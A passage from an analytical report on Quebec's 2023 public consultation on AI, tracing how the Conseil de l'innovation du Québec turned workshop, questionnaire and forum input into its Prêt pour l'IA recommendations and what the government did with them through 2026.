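These descriptions are partly compatible, because an organiser can welcome comments without running a formal consultation. In a formal consultation, people might expect the organiser to record submissions and explain what it did with each one. The sentence in the booklet was probably meant to lower such expectations. But it fits badly with the May plan, because if the only forum was not a consultation, the questionnaire was all that remained of the phase reserved for civil society.

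"Validate" was also too strong a word, because none of the forum's channels gave the audience a way to reject the Council's proposals, such as a vote or a question about each one. Silence could have meant agreement or too little time to form a view.

The forum was better suited to the booklet's other aims, which were to help people understand the benefits and risks of AI and to find blind spots that "future work" could address. A day of talks and questions can do both without changing any recommendations. The mention of future work also suggests that the Council did not expect to deal with every gap in its upcoming report.

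### What the forum could still change

Three of the four working sessions on the recommendations took place before the forum, and the fourth took place 25 days after it, on 27 November. All fourteen expert workshops had also ended before the forum, so the groups had none left in which to examine new ideas from the audience.

The governance theme was the furthest along. Hulin and Larivière-Mantha had finished their report at the end of October, and they added a short note to it after the forum. In it, they wrote that several participants had stressed the need to act without delay, and they took this as broad support for their proposals. It supports only part of them, because their first recommendation was to act immediately but also to beware of haste, so that the new rules would last and people would accept them as legitimate. They mentioned no objections in the note, and no changes to the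 report as a result of the forum.

There were still good reasons to hold the forum late. In June, the Council had only questions to offer, so a forum then would mostly have collected general hopes and fears, as the questionnaire did. By November, people could object to specific proposals, such as a regulator with the power to impose penalties. The Council could also learn of strong opposition before it sent anything to the government. And it had time to reword proposals, drop them or give them more weight in its final report, because it had said in October that it would draft the recommendations after the forum, and it delivered them only in January.

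The weakness of this argument is that the participants had little chance to prepare. Without the workshop notes, people who had not taken part in the workshops had to learn each set of proposals from a short talk and respond within the next half-hour or so. They could read the background reports beforehand, but these described the current situation. Experts might manage a useful objection under these conditions, but others would need time to read and talk to colleagues, and an association would usually need to consult its members. After three sessions of work on the recommendations, the Council and the co-leads also had a reason to prefer small corrections to a change of direction.

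The Council could have met most of these objections by publishing the draft recommendations a few weeks before the forum and inviting written comments. Because the governance report was ready only at the end of October, the Council would have had to move the forum to late November or December and give up its goal of finishing by the end of the year, which it missed anyway.

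## From the input to recommendations and government action, November 2023 to 2026

The Council delivered *Prêt pour l'IA* to the ministry in January 2024 and published it on 5 February. The report contains 12 priority recommendations and 25 complementary ones. The first two, a framework law on AI and an independent authority to enforce it, would have applied to companies as well as the state. By December 2026 the government seems to have adopted neither, although it had introduced new rules for its own use of AI.

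### How the Council chose the recommendations

The main authors were Sarah Gagnon-Turcotte, the Council's director for the adoption of innovation and AI, and Réjean Roy, a strategic adviser on AI at the Council. Both had also worked with the governance experts. Luc Sirois credited the co-leads with helping to propose the recommendations, but the Council did not list them as authors.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec explained its method in one short box. It said it first picked the 12 recommendations that would be decisive for a solid governance framework, then added 25 more to do justice to the "collective intelligence" of the participants. It called this a rigorous synthesis, but it published no criteria, no longlist of candidates and no table linking recommendations to workshops, questionnaire answers or forum comments. Readers cannot tell which proposals the Council rejected, or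 why. Some of the 12 also fit the stated test badly. More computing power, for example, may help Quebec's researchers without changing much about how the province governs AI.

The governance chapter closely follows the governance co-leads' October report, printed in the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec's file on the theme. Both texts treat generative AI as an exception, under almost the same heading, and list nearly the same powers for the new authority. So the experts were probably the main source for this chapter, and the questionnaire and forum at most supported what the experts had already proposed.

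The Council also seems to have written in a hurry. The text of the governance chapter introduces recommendation 1 as a review of labour law, which is recommendation 3, though the summary and the boxed version are correct. Another passage describes European negotiators as still hoping to agree on their AI law by the end of 2023. They reached a deal on 8 December, so the Council probably drafted that passage within two weeks of its last working session with the co-leads.

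### The twelve priorities

| Chapter | Priority recommendations | Complementary ones |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 1. Start work on a framework law. 2. Give its enforcement to an independent authority. | 4 |
| Work, democracy, culture and environment | 3. Review labour law and social policy. | 8 |
| Education and training | 4. Teach digital and AI skills from kindergarten to university. 5. Train people who can train workers. | 3 |
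| Research, business, computing and data | 6. Fund more research, especially in the social sciences and humanities. 7. Help firms develop and sell tools that test, control or certify AI. 8. Add computing power and support an international research body, a "CERN" for AI. 9. Build a bank of cultural data in French and Indigenous languages. 10. Adopt a strategy for sharing data. | 4 |
| The state | 11. Fund strategic AI projects in public bodies and municipalities. | 6 |
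| Conclusion | 12. Create a transitional steering committee. | 0 |

Five of the twelve priorities are in the chapter on research and business. The co-leads of theme 2, which covered that subject, ran organisations that handle public money for AI. Democracy and the environment received no priority recommendation, although questionnaire respondents had chosen manipulation of public opinion more often than any other risk. The Council's main answer to that risk was a complementary recommendation to strengthen Élections Québec, the electoral agency, so that it could study how AI affects elections and protect them from harmful uses. The Council did not explain why this ranked below the proposal for a bank of cultural data.

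Artists got a mixed result. The Council wanted Quebec to work with the federal government on copyright reform, so that developers could not put artists' work, voices or images into generative models without consent. But the only priority that deals directly with culture is the data bank, which is meant to make AI systems work better for Quebecers. The two ideas are compatible if contributors agree to take part. The result was weaker for Theme 6, which had no session at the forum and remained mainly as a complementary recommendation for a strategy on taking part in Canadian and international standards work.

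### The framework law and the authority

The Council proposed to regulate uses of AI and not, in general, the technology. The law would set guiding principles, drawing on the Montreal Declaration, a set of ten ethical principles that experts and citizens had worked out in 2017 and 2018. Regulations could then divide uses into four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk:** a ban on uses such as mass surveillance, manipulating children or scoring citizens by their behaviour.
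- **High risk:** binding rules, for instance where AI manages infrastructure or identifies people by their bodies in health care or aviation.
- **Limited risk:** minimum transparency, such as telling customers that they are chatting with a machine.
- **Minimal risk:** no particular control, as with a tool for booking restaurant tables.

The Conseil de l'innovation du Québec admitted that classifying risks would be hard and that nobody could foresee them all. General-purpose models are the hardest to classify because they have no single use. The Council thought the government might need rules for the most powerful models themselves, to avoid a loss of control. This partly addressed the fears of questionnaire respondents who thought AI would escape human control, though the Council did not recommend the moratorium that a few of them wanted. It did not say how powerful a model would have to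 be for such rules to apply, or what its developer would have to do.

The law would cover companies, public bodies and individuals that developed, distributed or used AI. The federal bill left out public bodies and individuals, and the Council saw this gap as a reason for a Quebec law. The Council also wanted penalties to vary with company size, so that they would deter the technology giants without scaring off start-ups.

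The authority would inspect, certify, handle complaints, impose penalties and write regulations, independently of the government of the day. The Council chose this design because a regulator could quickly reclassify a system as it became more capable. In response to the objection that unelected officials would be making important political choices, the Council proposed public consultation on every draft regulation and periodic reviews of the authority's powers. It modelled the authority on the financial regulator and the Office des professions, which oversees the professional orders.

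A harder problem is how the authority would work with existing bodies. The Council wanted it to direct and support their work on AI, and named the human rights commission and the Protecteur du citoyen, the province's ombudsman, among them. These institutions also need independence and might reasonably refuse direction from a new regulator. The governance experts had asked the government to create an entity, while the Council left open the option of using an existing one. That would be quicker and cheaper, but AI would be one duty among many.

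The Council did not think its consultation was enough to write the law. It called for a further democratic process that would include the most vulnerable Quebecers, and for a standing forum on AI. As an example, it gave the health and welfare commissioner's forum, where 18 citizens and 9 experts serve three-year terms. Yet it also wrote that its objectives for the framework reflected Quebecers' values, as the people it consulted had expressed and understood them. That claim is too strong, because the Council had chosen the workshop participants itself and had said in October that the questionnaire did not measure public opinion.

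### Transparency

Transparency ranked first among the principles in the questionnaire. In its report, the Council described a strong consensus on transparency and suggested giving everyone the right to be told when a company or public body serves them through an AI system. This is the clearest match between the public's input and the Council's report.

Even here, the idea could have come from sources other than the questionnaire. The experts on the state's use of AI had wanted citizens to know when they were dealing with a machine, and the governance experts had proposed a duty to inform users in some cases. Such requirements were also common in other countries' rules. Readers cannot check the Council's claim that a majority of participants favoured transparency, because the Council published no counts from the workshops or the forum.

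In a complementary recommendation, the Council said the law should include transparency among its principles. It offered the right only as one possible way to put that principle into law.

### Liability or risk

More respondents favoured legal liability than any other approach to regulation. The Council seems to have overridden them, proposing instead a law based on levels of risk, as the governance experts had. It cited the federal and European bills as precedents.

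This looks less serious given the survey's second question, on which a majority (52.4%) wanted rules that matched the severity of the risk, whereas liability had only a plurality. The Council therefore had a fair basis for grading the rules by risk.

The Council had less basis for the top level of its scheme, which would ban some uses of AI, because the majority option excluded outright bans. There are good arguments for banning the manipulation of children, but the Council could not take the 52.4% majority as support for the whole scheme.

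The Council also did little about liability. It recognised that victims of a biased algorithm may struggle to prove their case, and that existing law does not clearly set out how they can get redress. The governance experts had wanted the new law to give victims a remedy and to consider harm to groups as well as to individuals. The Council's outline of the law included complaints and penalties but no such remedy, and none of the twelve priorities deals with liability.

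### The steering committee

The governance experts had wanted their temporary steering committee to help the government and the legislature design the new framework and to respond to urgent cases. The Council adopted the proposal as recommendation 12 and wanted the government to set up the committee within three months of receiving the report, by about the end of April 2024.

The Council changed the committee's main task to drawing up an action plan for all 37 recommendations, with a timetable and a list of who would do what. The Council still wanted some measures to go ahead before the full framework was ready, but responding to urgent cases was no longer a stated part of the committee's mandate. The change made sense for a report that covered subjects ranging from schools to supercomputers. It also meant that if the government never formed the committee, nobody would be responsible for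 following up on the other recommendations.

### New rules for the state

Sirois said the consultation's scale was still unequalled in the world but offered no comparison. Many of the organisations with the most at stake in the report were not independent judges of it. Mila, the engineers' order and the Centrale des syndicats du Québec had each supplied a co-lead, so praise from them would be weak evidence that the recommendations were good, and the government's actions are a better test.

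The Quebec government acted first on its own use of AI. On 29 February 2024, less than four weeks after the report came out, it announced that public bodies would have to declare their AI projects. In June, the minister for cybersecurity and digital technology issued a statement of principles for their use of AI. By June 2026, 156 public bodies had declared at least 434 projects, according to *L'État québécois s'active sur le front de l'IA, soutient un haut fonctionnaire*, a Canadian Press story in L'Écho de Laval. The Council had recommended a public register of AI systems in government. The duty to declare projects gives officials much of the information needed for a register, but doesn't by itself make that information public.

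The next step came in the ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Mesures clés 2024-2026* (2025), a list of measures for AI in public administration. The ministry said that the measures reflected the needs of public bodies, good practice elsewhere and the Council's recommendations. It did not say which measure came from which source, but several are close to what the Council had proposed:

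- Public bodies would have to tell people which services use AI, and label images, video and audio that they make with generative AI.
- A directive would assign responsibilities and regulate automated decisions.
- Public bodies would get a tool for assessing the risks and effects of their systems.
- Government staff would receive continuing training in AI.

The first measure makes part of the Council's transparency proposal mandatory, but only for the state, so businesses such as banks and online shops would have no new duty. The list of measures also doesn't include a public register.

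The government was also cautious in its own use of AI. Officials dropped the public launch of a generative chatbot for the government's main website after finding too many errors in a 2024 trial. Jonathan Kelly, an assistant deputy minister, told the Canadian Press that the government would first use such tools internally, for example to help call-centre staff find answers faster. He gave no date for opening them to the public.

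The consultation also delayed another that the government had planned, on the use of AI in public administration, which its organisers probably did not want. The ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique wrote that, because of the Council's work, it would consult citizens later, to complement that work. The Council had mostly heard from experts and highly educated volunteers, so its work was a poor reason to delay asking everyone else, although there was a case for avoiding two overlapping consultations in one year. The ministry set no new date. Its only measure under the aim of keeping up a dialogue with citizens was to work with the AI sector to look for ways that AI could reduce the digital divide.

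### The law, the authority and the committee

The ministry promised only to continue analysing what Quebec needed in a wider law and to draft proposals "si requis" (if required). It marked this measure as continuing work from its 2021–2023 plan. More than a year after the Council had urged the government to start on a framework law without delay, the official position was still to study the question, as it had been before the consultation.

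Nothing on the public record indicates that the government later created the law, the authority or the steering committee. The best evidence is *Budget 2026-2027*, a brief in which the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec asked the government for money and so had every reason to list its successes. The Council said it had inspired a new tax credit for research and innovation, which followed another of its reports. Among its achievements in AI, it listed producing *Prêt pour l'IA*, but no law, authority or committee that had resulted from that report. This evidence is indirect, and a committee could have met without publicity, though a new statute or regulator would be much harder to miss.

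Political turnover may have contributed. Pierre Fitzgibbon, the minister who had given the mandate, left the government in September 2024, and Éric Caire, the minister for cybersecurity and digital technology, resigned in February 2025. Christine Fréchette replaced François Legault as premier on 15 April 2026 (Arbour, Bélanger and colleagues, 2026, *Coups d'œil parlementaires*). But turnover cannot explain the first months, when Fitzgibbon was still in office and the deadline for the committee passed.

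L'Écho de Laval's *Culture* reported that a committee concluded in June 2026 that Quebec needed its own AI strategy for culture. In September, ahead of the general election, the main parties still disagreed about the place of AI in society and the state, according to Hébert-Bernier (2026) in *Élections : quelle place pour l'IA au Québec?*.

### The Council after the report

The Council continued under Sirois. In December 2026, the radio station 106.9 Mauricie still introduced Sirois as Quebec's chief innovator in *La culture d'innovation, c'est d'avoir le goût de se dépasser*. The economy ministry evaluated the Council's work from April 2023 to March 2025, a period that includes almost the whole consultation. According to the Council, the ministry found the results satisfactory and all targets exceeded. The evaluation covered the Council as a whole, so it doesn't show how the ministry judged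 the consultation itself.

Regulation was no longer prominent in the work of the Conseil de l'innovation du Québec. In its budget brief, the Council asked for 4.8 million dollars a year for three years and described its AI team's job as speeding up AI adoption in companies and public bodies. That August it was consulting on a new report about accelerating innovation, *De l'incertitude à l'action* (2026). The Council's *Rapport d'impact 2021-2026* (2026) lists three of the fifteen co-leads, Rémi Quirion, Julien Billot and Kathy Malas, among its directors.

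The consultation figures changed again in the Council's budget brief. It reported 14 co-chairs, one fewer than there had been, and more than 1,500 participants, apparently once more counting forum registrations as people.

### Bill C-27 and the federal consultation of 2025

Bill C-27 died on 6 January 2025, when the prorogation of Parliament ended the session. The Council had wanted Quebec's law to fit with the federal one while covering those it left out. Now there was no federal law to fit with, and a Quebec law would have a much larger gap to fill. Ottawa adopted a new national AI strategy, but *Une structure sans cadre réglementaire* (2026), published on the Quebec legal news site Droit-inc, describes it as a structure without a regulatory framework.

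The federal government had prepared for that strategy with a public consultation in October 2025. It lasted one month, while the Council's work took nine, but it drew more than 11,000 responses, compared with the Council's 422. Federal officials disclosed that they had used language models to sort and summarise the answers, whereas the Council never explained who had sorted the 100,000 words its respondents wrote, or with what tools. More than 160 organisations and individuals signed an open letter against the federal consultation, objecting to the rushed schedule and to an expert task force they considered too close to industry. The Council had allowed more time and relied more on academics, but its workshops included no consumer association or civil liberties group, so a slower timetable would have addressed only part of the letter's complaint.
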